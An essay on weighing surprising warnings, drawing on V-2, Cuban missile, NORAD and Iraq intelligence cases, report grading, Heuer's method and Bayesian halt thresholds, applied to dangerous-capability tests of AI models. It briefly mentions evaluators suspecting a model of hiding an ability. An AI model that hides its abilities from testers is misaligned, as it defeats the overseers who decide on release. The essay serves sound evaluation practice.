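The first estimate of the weight was close largely by luck, since it was for a rocket believed to be 95 feet long, more than twice the real length. In his lecture, Jones contrasted his own accurate figure with the rocket experts' 80 tons, but he left out the estimate of 40 to 80 tons that air scientific intelligence had given in June 1943.

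On 25 October Cherwell still expected the rocket to prove a "mare's nest", meaning an illusion, and was thinking of a weapon of about 60 tons. He had good reason to doubt that the Germans would build such a weapon, and they weren't building one. But he treated an argument against one design as an argument against any long-range rocket. A sceptic can make the same mistake about an AI model by showing that it could not have broken into a system by the method first reported, and concluding that it did not break in, when it may have used another method.

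New information about fuel did more to change minds than argument did. A British fuel expert visited the United States in the summer of 1943 and learned of liquid fuels that a pump could feed into the combustion chamber. Ten of the eleven scientists and technicians on a committee then agreed that a rocket of the size in the photographs could carry a warhead of at least a ton for 200 miles.

The government had not waited for them. On 29 June the committee chose to bomb Peenemünde once the nights were long enough, and on 17 August the RAF sent 597 aircraft. Forty did not return, and the raid killed 735 people. The decision made sense even if Cherwell was right about the hoax, because Peenemünde was an important research station. The Germans were also testing the flying bomb there.

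After the raid the Germans moved rocket production underground and most test launches to Poland. Jones estimated that this delayed them by several months. They also had serious technical trouble. Of 57 attempts to launch rockets in Poland up to mid-March 1944, only four put a rocket in the target area. The raid was only one of the reasons the first V-2s didn't reach London until September 1944.

In *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, Sandys (1943) matched his advice to the evidence about each site. At Watten in northern France, the Germans were building a plant that seemed designed to handle heavy objects and large quantities of liquid, and engineers could find no ordinary purpose for it. He recommended bombing it soon, although he expected only temporary damage. Nearby Wissant had guarded concrete platforms within 130 miles of London, but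 no conclusive evidence connected them with rockets, so he recommended keeping watch. American bombers attacked Watten the next day and wrecked it. The Germans had intended to store, fuel and launch V-2s there.

Jones thought that the War Office had raised the alarm too early, before anyone knew enough to act on it. The exaggerated accounts of the rocket did cause problems. Officials calculated that one landing every hour for a month could in theory kill 108,000 Londoners, and photographic interpreters wasted much effort looking for giant launching mortars. But the same alarm led to Sandys's appointment, and he persuaded the government to bomb Peenemünde. An early warning can be worth giving even when its details are wrong, as long as it gives people something to check or a precaution to take.

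### Four situations

Jones later listed the possible combinations of success and failure in developing a new weapon. Walker (1967) quotes the list in a book review, *The Mare's Nest by David Irving*.

| | The enemy succeeds | The enemy fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Our experts succeed** | The normal intelligence problem | Hard, because someone must prove that the enemy has nothing |
| **Our experts fail or do not try** | Hardest to believe | No intelligence problem |

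The German atomic bomb programme failed, but Jones had to search very thoroughly before he could say with confidence that there was little to find. With the V-2, the Germans succeeded at something British experts had not seriously tried. Jones thought such successes were hard to accept because people tend to assume that anything they have not done themselves cannot be done or isn't worth doing.

An AI developer faces that difficulty when its own testers fail to get an ability out of a model but an outside team reports success. The developer's failure counts against the report only to the extent that its testers tried the same methods with similar skill and time. Similarly, British experience with solid-fuel rockets was poor evidence about what German engineers could do with liquid fuel.

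### Missiles in Cuba

In the Cuban case the sceptics were intelligence analysts themselves, and they doubted the Soviet Union's willingness to act rather than its technical ability. In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships carried weapons to Cuba on an unprecedented scale. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), that the Soviet Union was mainly trying to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. They judged that installing medium- or intermediate-range nuclear missiles there would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", although the first of those missiles had probably already arrived.

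Analysts had reason to distrust reports from Cuba. In an internal review, *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, Lehman (1962) counted 211 reports of missile activity there in the CIA's files from before 1962. Every one was false or a misreading of something else. Between May and October 1962, photographic interpreters checked another 138 raw reports. Only three described missile activity that the interpreters could not connect with the defensive missiles known to be there, and photographs contradicted all three.

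By Price's reckoning, after 211 false reports in a row, the next report has about a one in 213 chance of being true. That estimate holds only while circumstances stay the same, and the shipments of July and August were a large change. Lehman criticised the analysts for giving this change too little weight. They were still thinking of slow Soviet aid programmes, despite good evidence that this one was moving much faster and that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. The Soviet Union had also just taken an unusual risk in Indonesia, where its crews manned submarines on war patrols during a crisis with the Dutch.

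John McCone, the director of the CIA, reached a different conclusion from much the same evidence. The Soviets were building expensive anti-aircraft defences in Cuba, and he asked what on the island was worth the expense. He cabled from the Riviera on 10 September that the defences might be there to hide nuclear missiles from spy planes. He had no direct evidence of missiles. A fact that both sides accept can favour an unlikely explanation, as the defences did here, if the likely explanation accounts for it poorly.

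Two eyewitness reports eventually led to the discovery of the missiles. On 12 September someone in Havana saw a convoy carrying long objects under canvas, and on 17 September someone else saw a convoy heading for San Cristóbal, in western Cuba. The CIA circulated the first report on 21 September, two days after the estimate. Keeley (2022), in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, calls it part of the first credible intelligence on the missiles. When the second report arrived on 27 September, analysts noticed that its details matched the first and asked for photographs.

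They did not know that no plane was due to fly over the area. On 10 September officials had restricted flights by the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, after one strayed over Soviet territory and another was lost over China. The new routes avoided the anti-aircraft missiles and so also missed the nuclear ones, and bad weather delayed even those flights. Nobody photographed San Cristóbal for several weeks, so there were no pictures that could have shown missiles there. A U-2 crossed the area on 14 October and found them.

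Sherman Kent, who had led the office that drafted the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He wrote that his analysts had asked the right question and weighed the evidence with open minds. The CIA's inspector general found eight reports, among more than a thousand pieces of information, that pointed to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have made analysts stop and think, but none of those had arrived by 19 September. The Soviet leadership had been cautious in earlier crises, and he thought the American reaction proved that placing the missiles was a blunder. He wrote that his analysts had been wrong because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake."

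Kent also rejected the obvious remedy of reporting the worst thing an enemy could do, because readers would either stop listening or be frightened into a bad decision.

Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replies that the estimate depended on an untested assumption that Moscow understood how angry Americans were about Cuba. In Smith's account, Khrushchev thought that the missiles, once working, would deter the United States from acting. The analysts needed only to consider that he might see the risks differently, not to predict a mistake.

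Kent's defence of the probability judgment is good. After 211 false reports and with no direct evidence, analysts could reasonably think the missiles unlikely. But missiles would have been serious enough to be worth looking for anyway. Kent considers only a firm prediction or crying wolf, when analysts could also have given a modest warning and asked for more photographs. The estimate may not have affected the search much. Lehman found no sign that anyone had cited it as a reason against flights, and officials had restricted them before it appeared.

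American analysts made a similar error in October 1973, when they judged war between Israel and its Arab neighbours unlikely. Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, discusses the case in an essay that Bruce (2016) introduces in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. The analysts thought Egypt would not attack until it had rebuilt its air force, which would take years. Egypt planned instead to hold off Israeli aircraft with anti-aircraft missiles. As with the V-2, people mistook an argument against one method for an argument against every method.

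A supervisor later told Davis that the analysts under him had decided not to panic until they saw one particular sign. When it appeared, they waited for a second and then a third, and by then the war had begun. Evaluators run the same risk if they decide what would convince them only after seeing each new result.

### False warnings of missile attack

On 9 November 1979, officers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks, were right to doubt a warning. Their screens showed a mass Soviet launch, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software for simulating an attack had fed data into the live display. According to memos by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) in *NORAD False Alarm*, the officers noticed within a minute that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They judged the warning false in less than six minutes, or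 eight according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

The lack of confirmation was much stronger evidence here than in Cuba. If the satellites would detect a real mass attack 99 times in 100, then detecting nothing divides the odds of an attack by about a hundred. The photographs of Cuba left out the area in question, so the lack of confirmation there did not change the odds.

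Officers took some precautions while they checked the warning. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of nuclear forces, but Kimball (2019) writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert.

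More false warnings followed in 1980. In June a computer inserted the digit 2 into reports that should have shown zero missiles. The reports showed two missiles, then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although engineers could not make it fail again in tests.

During one of the false alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from phoning the president when a third call told him that other systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to June 1980.

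On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, had about ten minutes to decide whether they were real. He called it a false alarm because his briefings had led him to expect any American attack to be massive and because ground radar showed nothing, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, and the system had entered service before it was fully ready. Investigators later found that a satellite had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

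The lack of radar detections was weak evidence at first, because radar would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. The number of missiles reported was more useful evidence. A fault could easily produce a report of five, whereas an American attack would almost certainly involve hundreds. Evaluators can likewise check whether the whole pattern of an AI's results is what the ability would produce. A model that solves the hardest tasks but fails easy ones needing the same skills may have already seen the answers to the hard ones.

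Petrov's decision to disbelieve an alarm is a poor model for a developer who wants to release an AI system despite a worrying test. Passing the warning on could have led to an irreversible nuclear strike, so doubting it was also the cautious choice. For a developer, releasing the system is harder to undo than delaying it, so the cautious choice is to wait while people check the test result.

### Iraq in 2002

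Analysts can overcorrect after missing a threat, as they did with Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme had been much more advanced than Western agencies had thought. Iraq had also used chemical weapons in the 1980s and repeatedly misled inspectors. By 2002, American analysts therefore had strong reasons to expect hidden weapons.

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The evidence was weaker than the conclusion. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball had described mobile biological laboratories to German intelligence, but the Americans had not been able to question him themselves, and he later admitted that he had lied. The CIA thought that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for enriching uranium, but specialists at the US Department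 of Energy correctly judged that they were better suited to artillery rockets.

The dispute over the tubes shows the danger of applying Jones's rule carelessly. In 1940 the intelligence officer was right and the technical expert was wrong, but in 2002 the reverse was true. Questioning every source equally, as Jones instructed, would have helped in both cases, but routinely overruling technical experts would have helped only in 1940.

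Analysts also tended to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had hidden its weapons well. If finding no weapons supports the belief that a country has them as much as finding some does, no inspection can weaken that belief. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but they had not finished when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stockpiles in the 1990s. Evaluators who suspect an AI model of hiding an ability can make the same mistake unless they say in advance what result would count against their suspicion.

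### Hindsight and the cases nobody hears about

All these cases look clearer now than they did at the time. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor and later compared it with Cuba, distinguished signals, which point to the coming event, from noise, the much larger amount of information that points elsewhere. After the event, the signals are easy to pick out. In 1962 the two convoy reports arrived among thousands of others, and in September alone the CIA circulated 882 reports on events inside Cuba. Davis adds that critics who know the outcome overestimate how well they would have done.

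The political scientist Richard Betts argued in 1978 that intelligence failures are inevitable, because the evidence is ambiguous and a safeguard against one kind of error often makes another more likely. Analysts who believe warnings more readily will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms.

Famous cases are also a biased sample. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts dismiss 1,000 reports as impossible and 20 of them are true. Historians write about the 20, and hardly anyone remembers the other 980. A reader of those histories would conclude that experts who say "impossible" are nearly always wrong, when they were right 98% of the time.

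False alarms can also be missing from the public record. Petrov's false alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s, and researchers learned only decades later of an American one from May 1980. After the 1979 incident, Marshall Shulman, an adviser at the State Department, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence". Because the well-known cases are an incomplete record, nobody can use them to calculate how often a surprising warning is true.

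Lehman's review counts the false reports as well as the true ones, which is unusual. Analysts who doubted every report of missiles in Cuba before 1962 would have been right all 211 times. By October 1962, analysts still had reason to doubt the two convoy reports because of that record, but it didn't justify keeping the U-2 on the ground.

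## How intelligence analysts grade reports and compare explanations

Intelligence analysts mostly work from reports that other people collected, so they need to know how far to trust each one. Many services give each report a two-part grade, usually using the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. The grade combines a letter for the source with a number for the information.

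| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

F means that the source has no record, and 6 means that nothing already known bears on the claim, so neither is the lowest grade. The anonymous Oslo report of 1939 would have been roughly an F6.

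Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but Baker, McKendry and Mace found in 1968 that they mostly chose matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3. A number that matches the letter adds little information. Readers also interpret the grades inconsistently. In 1975 Samet gave US Army captains a graded report about each of two camps and asked which camp was more likely to be attacked. Samet later asked them what probability each grade implied. In a third of cases, the probabilities contradicted the earlier choice or favoured neither camp.

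Grades cause the most trouble when the source's reliability and the information's credibility don't match. Mandel and colleagues (2023) asked analysts to judge the same graded information twice, and the two answers differed more for mismatched pairs like A5 and E1 than for A1 and E5. The reports that matter most here are A5s, startling claims from trusted sources, so the code works worst for them.

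A grade also doesn't determine how valuable a report is. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people rate graded information separately for accuracy, informativeness, trustworthiness and usefulness. A report can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a report that it rained in Havana may be accurate but useless.

### Counting the prior twice

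Under an older NATO standard, analysts gave information a poor grade, 5, if it contradicted earlier reports or differed markedly from the target's established pattern of behaviour. A report could therefore get a poor grade just for being surprising. An analyst who also considers how unlikely the claim was beforehand counts the same doubt twice.

The hacking test from earlier shows how much this can distort an estimate. The positive result had a likelihood ratio of 18, which raised the panel's estimate from 1% to 15%. Suppose the officer who passes on the result does this calculation and grades the result "improbable", meaning 15%. The analyst treats the 15% as a measure of how good the test was and combines it with a prior of 1%. That gives odds of 18/99 × 1/99, or a probability of about 0.2%, so a positive result has cut the estimate to about a fifth of what it was before the test. If the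 officer had passed on the likelihood ratio of 18, the analyst would have reached 15%.

Double counting also makes expected results too convincing. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model lacks an ability, and a negative test result is three times as likely if the model lacks the ability as if it has it. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the ability should fall from 10% to 3.6%. If the result's grade already includes the developer's confidence, the analyst counts that confidence twice and gets 0.4%.

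An analyst makes a similar error by grading a report 1 because other sources confirm it, and then counting those sources again as separate evidence.

Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such schemes hide subjective judgement instead of guiding it. They would replace the single rigid scale with flexible guidelines that suit the context and include numerical probabilities. For a surprising AI result, the most useful numbers are the test's detection and false-alarm rates, which don't depend on how likely the ability seemed before the test.

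An informant has no measured false-alarm rate, and many AI tests don't either, so these figures will often be guesses. But a reader can challenge a guess of 5% more easily than a grade of "doubtful". To keep their prior beliefs from influencing these guesses, evaluators can write down the error rates before they run the test, or have someone who doesn't know the result grade the test's reliability. They should also revise the grade as the source's track record grows.

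### Grading the cryptography statement of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses did not immediately threaten the public or affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the same month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use.

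The companies deserve about a B as a source. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. That record counts in their favor, but both companies gain when people think their models are powerful.

On the older definition, the claim would have started as a 5 because it conflicted with long experience of these algorithms surviving attack. That grade would have described what cryptographers expected, which belongs in the prior. The British confirmation makes it a 1. The British agency got its information from the US government, so if the claim had rested on an eyewitness, the two governments would have counted as a single source. But a competent reader can check a mathematical argument no matter who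 supplied it. The copy of the statement on OpenAI's website adds no confirmation because it is the same text.

"Not an immediate threat" is a separate claim and needs its own grade, perhaps B2. The British agency agreed with it, but the claim depends partly on what other laboratories and governments can do, and the companies point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. The companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. This suggests that they think the weakness matters in practice.

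A report about the government's reaction has weaker support. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story, repeats a *New York Times* report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The agency did not immediately respond to AFP. An unconfirmed report from a reputable newspaper rates about B3, no matter how many other outlets repeat it.

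Withholding the methods limits who can look for mistakes. The blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains how outsiders could check Anthropic's July results. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the keys. The AES result only speeds up an attack, which is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof would help, but experts would still have to check that the theorem expressed the intended claim. In December, only people with access to the findings could do any of this. A developer with a dangerous test result that it cannot publish can likewise let an outside body examine the details in confidence and announce its verdict.

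### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Grades apply to one report at a time. They don't tell an analyst which explanation best accounts for all the evidence. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, set out a method for that, which he had developed at the CIA. He thought that most analysts picked the answer they suspected was right, looked for support, and stopped when they found it. Much of that support would have fitted other answers equally well. His Analysis of Competing Hypotheses has eight steps:

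1. List the possible explanations, with help from people who see the problem differently. More than about seven become unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments, including assumptions and things one would expect to see but doesn't.
3. Draw up a matrix and mark whether each item fits each explanation, taking one item at a time.
4. Reword or add explanations, and remove items that fit all of them.
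5. Judge each explanation by the evidence against it, trying to reject it.
6. Ask what would change if the few decisive items were wrong.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, not only the favourite.
8. Say in advance what later events would change the conclusion.

Heuer compared evidence that fits every explanation to a patient's high temperature, which shows that the patient is ill but not what the illness is. He also warned against rejecting an explanation merely because nothing supports it yet. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American agencies had reported no signs of a coming test. Heuer asked whether they could have expected to see any if India was hiding its preparations.

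Suppose a model passes a hacking test that experts thought beyond it. A security specialist set up its tools and answered its questions during the test. The evaluators then give it tasks written last week, and it passes those too. Reviewers who don't know the scores confirm that the break-ins worked. Heuer puts the explanations across the top of the matrix, but it is easier to read with them down the side.

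| Explanation | High score | Passes new tasks | Reviewers confirm break-ins | Items against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability present | Fits | Fits | Fits | 0 |
| Leaked answers | Fits | Against | Fits | 1 |
| Faulty grading | Fits | Fits | Against | 1 |
| Ability only with expert help | Fits | Fits | Fits | 0 |

The high score fits every explanation in the matrix, so it doesn't help choose between them, even though it was the result that alarmed everyone. The two later checks count against leaked answers and faulty grading. Two explanations remain, and the obvious next check is to run the test again without the specialist.

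The matrix cannot show which surviving explanation is more likely. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) makes this objection, noting that the method ignores how plausible each explanation was at the start. Heuer does allow analysts to replace the marks with probabilities, and if they also add prior probabilities for the explanations, they can apply Bayes' rule.

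Suppose that before the test the panel gave a 1% chance that the model has the ability, 4% that it has the ability only with help, 4% that the answers leaked, and 3% that the grading is faulty. (These numbers are invented.) Suppose also that each of these four explanations would produce a high score equally often, and that nothing else would. Each later finding has a 90% probability under an explanation it fits and a 5% probability under one it counts against, and the findings are independent given the explanation.

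| Explanation | After the high score | After both checks | If it then passes without the specialist | If it then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability present | 8% | 19% | 62% | 3% |
| Leaked answers | 33% | 4% | 14% | 1% |
| Faulty grading | 25% | 3% | 10% | under 1% |
| Ability only with expert help | 33% | 74% | 14% | 96% |

After both checks, the two explanations with no evidence against them have probabilities of 19% and 74%. If the model failed the rerun, that would nearly settle the matter. The model would still be dangerous, but the danger would come from skilled attackers rather than beginners, and the developer would have to ask what safeguards would stop them.

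### Does the method improve judgement?

After the September 2001 attacks and the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, a 2004 American law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques, and Heuer's became one of the best known of these. Experiments have not supported either of its advocates' beliefs, that it would probably help and that it would almost certainly do no harm.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether the suspect in each of six graffiti cases was a gang member or a street artist. For each case, participants had a background check worded in terms such as "likely" and two informants with Admiralty grades. They had first said what probability each word or grade meant to them, so the researchers could calculate what each person should have concluded from those probabilities.

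People who used Heuer's method did no better than people who used none. Both groups gave the two explanations probabilities that added up to more than 100%, gave different answers to cases with the same structure, and changed their minds too little. Users of the method also treated uninformative evidence as informative. For example, they tended to mark a 50% chance that someone is a gang member as supporting the explanation it mentioned, although it favours neither.

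The earlier experiments that Karvetski and Mandel describe are no more encouraging. Whitesmith found in 2019 that the method did not reduce people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believed. In 2018 Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami found that intelligence analysts told to use the method gave less coherent and marginally less accurate probabilities than analysts who were not. A later look at the same data found that the analysts told to use it were also less likely to use information about base rates, which is a serious fault when judging how far to believe a surprising result.

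Another weakness is that users can count overlapping evidence more than once. In an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, users treated two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. An evaluator who lists three benchmarks built from the same tasks would count what is really one result three times in the matrix.

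Listing explanations may still help. In the graffiti experiment, the researchers supplied both explanations, so they couldn't test whether listing helps people think of ones they would otherwise miss. The participants also weren't analysts, and the study measured whether their answers were consistent, not whether they were right. Evaluators should probably use Heuer's list and matrix to find explanations and choose the next check, then calculate the probabilities separately.

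### Bayesian estimates at the CIA

CIA analysts tried that kind of calculation decades ago. In 1972 Jack Zlotnick described an application of Bayes' rule to the Cuban missile crisis, and Charles Fisk compared Bayesian with conventional warning estimates for the Sino-Soviet border dispute. Nicholas Schweitzer later described how analysts used the rule to keep a running estimate of the chance of war in the Middle East.

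An analyst who works this way gives each item its own likelihood ratio and then multiplies the ratios. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst in September 1962 starts with a 2% chance of nuclear missiles in Cuba. The analyst judges the scale of the shipments to be twice as likely if missiles were coming as if they were not, the costly air defences three times as likely, and the two matching convoy reports five times as likely. Even the convoy reports, the strongest item, would raise the probability to only 9% on their own, so a sensible analyst could dismiss each item in turn. Together, the three items multiply the odds by 30 and raise the probability to 38%. The calculation is sound only if each ratio allows for the items already counted, since the large shipments and new air defences were partly the same fact.

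Analysts still followed this practice only occasionally. The National Research Council committee found in 2011 that they rarely expressed their beliefs as probabilities. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint American estimates, had declined in 2007 to give precise figures because they "would imply more rigor than we intend." The work involved was probably another obstacle. With ten items of evidence and four explanations, analysts have to estimate 40 probabilities and revise them as events unfold.

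The committee did not accept that numbers were inappropriate or too hard to teach. Words can conceal large disagreements. Heuer thought "probably true" could mean anything from 55% to 85%. Canadian analysts who gave numerical probabilities were well calibrated. To avoid false precision, the committee suggested describing the quality of the evidence alongside each number and showing how the number would change under different assumptions. An evaluation team could show this change in one sentence by giving the probability for two different false-alarm rates.

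Training also seems to help. In Mandel's study, analysts judged the probabilities of two explanations in each of eight problems, then chose between them. Only 53% always chose the explanation they had rated more probable. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning with diagrams showing counts of cases, 83% did.

### Checks on entrenched belief

Calculation helps little if everyone who supplies the numbers holds the same mistaken belief, and expertise can make this problem worse. Jack Davis, in the essay that Bruce introduces, calls this the "paradox of expertise". He argues that the people who know a subject's normal patterns best have the most to unlearn when those patterns change. In August 1978, five months before revolution drove out the shah, a CIA analyst who had worked on Iran for more than twenty years judged that the country was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation. A senior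 analyst who misjudged Eastern Europe in 1989 recalled that the more expert his colleagues were, the longer they took to see what was happening.

Davis doubted that warning people about such biases would cure them, and compared them to optical illusions, which deceive even people who know about them. He still valued expert habits of thought, which usually lead to the right answer and let analysts finish their work. He proposed adding procedures that make people consider alternatives.

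In a key-assumptions review, a team writes down what its conclusion takes for granted and asks what supports each item. Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, wrote in his foreword to Heuer's book that a faulty premise often turned out to be a conclusion from the analysts' own model rather than an observation. In 1973 such a list would have included "Egypt cannot attack without a stronger air force", and someone would have had to ask whether Egypt had another way to deal with Israeli aircraft. In a dispute over an AI test, both sides need a list. The sceptics may assume that the model had no more help than last year's did, and the people who believe the result may assume that nobody had published the tasks.

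Assigned dissent gives one person the job of arguing against the prevailing view. The 1973 failure shows why this may have to be a formal job. According to Davis, the chairman of the intelligence agencies' warning committee was worried enough to call in the CIA's Middle East experts two weeks in a row. He deferred to them both times because they had studied the region for years and he had only recently begun to read about it in detail. An assigned dissenter would have had time to study the evidence and a duty to write down the opposing case.

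Colleagues can easily ignore someone whose job is to disagree, so a dissenter should propose a check as well as make an argument. For example, if most of the team thinks the specialist did the difficult part of the hacking test, the dissenter should ask for a run without the specialist.

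## Deriving a halt threshold from probabilities and costs

After one positive result, the panel that began at 1% puts the chance that the model has the hacking ability at 15%. Whether the developer should stop the release depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The rule

Call the probability that the model has the ability *p*. Halting the release costs an amount *D* whether or not the model has the ability, because the company loses sales and customers go without the product. Releasing the model without extra safeguards costs nothing if the model lacks the ability and an amount *H* if it has it. The expected cost of releasing, meaning the average over many such decisions, is *p* × *H*. Halting is therefore cheaper when

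p × H > D, or p > D/H

The halt threshold is D/H. If a halt costs $1 billion and a release would do $20 billion of harm, the threshold is 5%. (These figures are invented, as are the later ones that no source is named for.)

If the threshold for halting is 5%, one positive result with a likelihood ratio of 18 is enough to halt for someone who began at 1%, who is now at 15%, but not for someone who began at 0.1%, who is now at 1.8% and should release. Both are following the same rule, and both think the result is probably a false alarm. The decision changes at a prior of about 0.29%, because a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and dividing by 18 gives odds of 1 to 342. Two experts with priors of 1% and 10% disagree about the model, but both should halt because both priors are above 0.29%.

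The same rule applies to negative results. Someone who was 60% sure that the model had the ability would still be 14% sure after one negative result from this test, and should keep the release on hold. A second, independent negative would lower the probability to 1.6%, which is low enough to release.

Kaur derives nearly the same rule, but counts a delay as a loss only when it was unnecessary. That changes the threshold in the example from 5% to 4.8%. In Kaur's own example, a regulator starts at even odds and treats an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay, so a clean result has to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold to justify release. If a dangerous model would give harmful output on one prompt in 100, and an acceptable model on one in 200, that takes 915 prompts without harmful output. If both rates are a hundred times lower, it takes 92,097.

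### Holding the release for a second test

The developer can also put the release on hold while it runs another test. Suppose the hold costs $0.1 billion and the new test is independent of the first, with the same 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate. The developer will halt if the result is positive and release if it is negative.

For the person at 15%, the expected cost is $0.59 billion. The hold itself costs $0.1 billion. The test has an 18% chance of coming out positive and causing a $1 billion halt, which adds $0.18 billion. The chance that the model has the ability and the test misses it is 1.5%, which adds 1.5% of $20 billion, or $0.31 billion.

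| | Prior of 1% | Prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after the first positive | 15% | 1.8% |
| Expected cost of releasing now | $3.08bn | $0.35bn |
| Cost of halting now | $1bn | $1bn |
| Expected cost of holding for a second test | $0.59bn | $0.20bn |

Both people prefer the hold. The first would otherwise halt, and the hold gives the release an 82% chance of going ahead. The second would otherwise release, and the hold would catch nine out of ten dangerous models. The hold would be worth up to $0.51 billion to the first person and $0.25 billion to the second.

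The second result also settles their disagreement about whether to halt, even if they never agree on the prior. If it is positive, their probabilities will be 77% and 24%, and both will want to halt. If it is negative, their probabilities will be 1.9% and 0.2%, and both will want to release.

Doctors face the same choice when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described what *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* calls the therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which a doctor with no further tests available is indifferent between treating and not treating. The threshold depends on the stakes. As *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain of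 cancer before starting chemotherapy.

Pauker and Kassirer added the option of a further test in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which gave them two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. The doctor should run the test and act on its result only between the two thresholds.

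The example has two such thresholds as well. In billions of dollars, the expected cost of the hold is

0.1 + 0.9p + 0.05(1 − p) + (0.1p × 20) = 0.15 + 2.85p

Releasing costs 20*p*, which is less than the cost of the hold if *p* is below about 0.9%. Halting costs 1, which is less than the cost of the hold if *p* is above about 30%. Between those values, the hold costs least. Anyone whose prior was between about 0.05% and 2.3% should want the hold after one positive result, so people whose priors differ by a factor of more than 40 can agree on it.

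A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose the second test shares the flaw described earlier, which causes 4 of the 5 percentage points of false alarms. The person at 15% would then move to 17% after a positive result or 8% after a negative one, and would halt either way. The person at 1.8% would move to 2% or 0.9%, and would release either way. The second test is therefore not worth $0.1 billion to either person.

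Telling senior staff about a result is much less disruptive than holding a release, so a developer can set the threshold for reporting even lower than the threshold for a hold. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that staff must report and those that would trigger a pause. The recommendation is for a government-run project, but the reasoning applies equally to a company.

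### Estimating the harm

So far *H* has been an invented figure. Luca Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published in 2025 by the research organisation GovAI, shows how one might derive it from test results. Righetti uses the earlier case, in which AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who could synthesise a virus like influenza.

He first estimates that 89,000 people could make such a virus without being stopped, and that AI raises the number to 981,000. He puts the rate of attempts at 0.3 per million a year among biologists with laboratory doctorates and lower among everyone else, though he assumes that better odds of success would lead more of the others to try. He estimates that an attack has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average.

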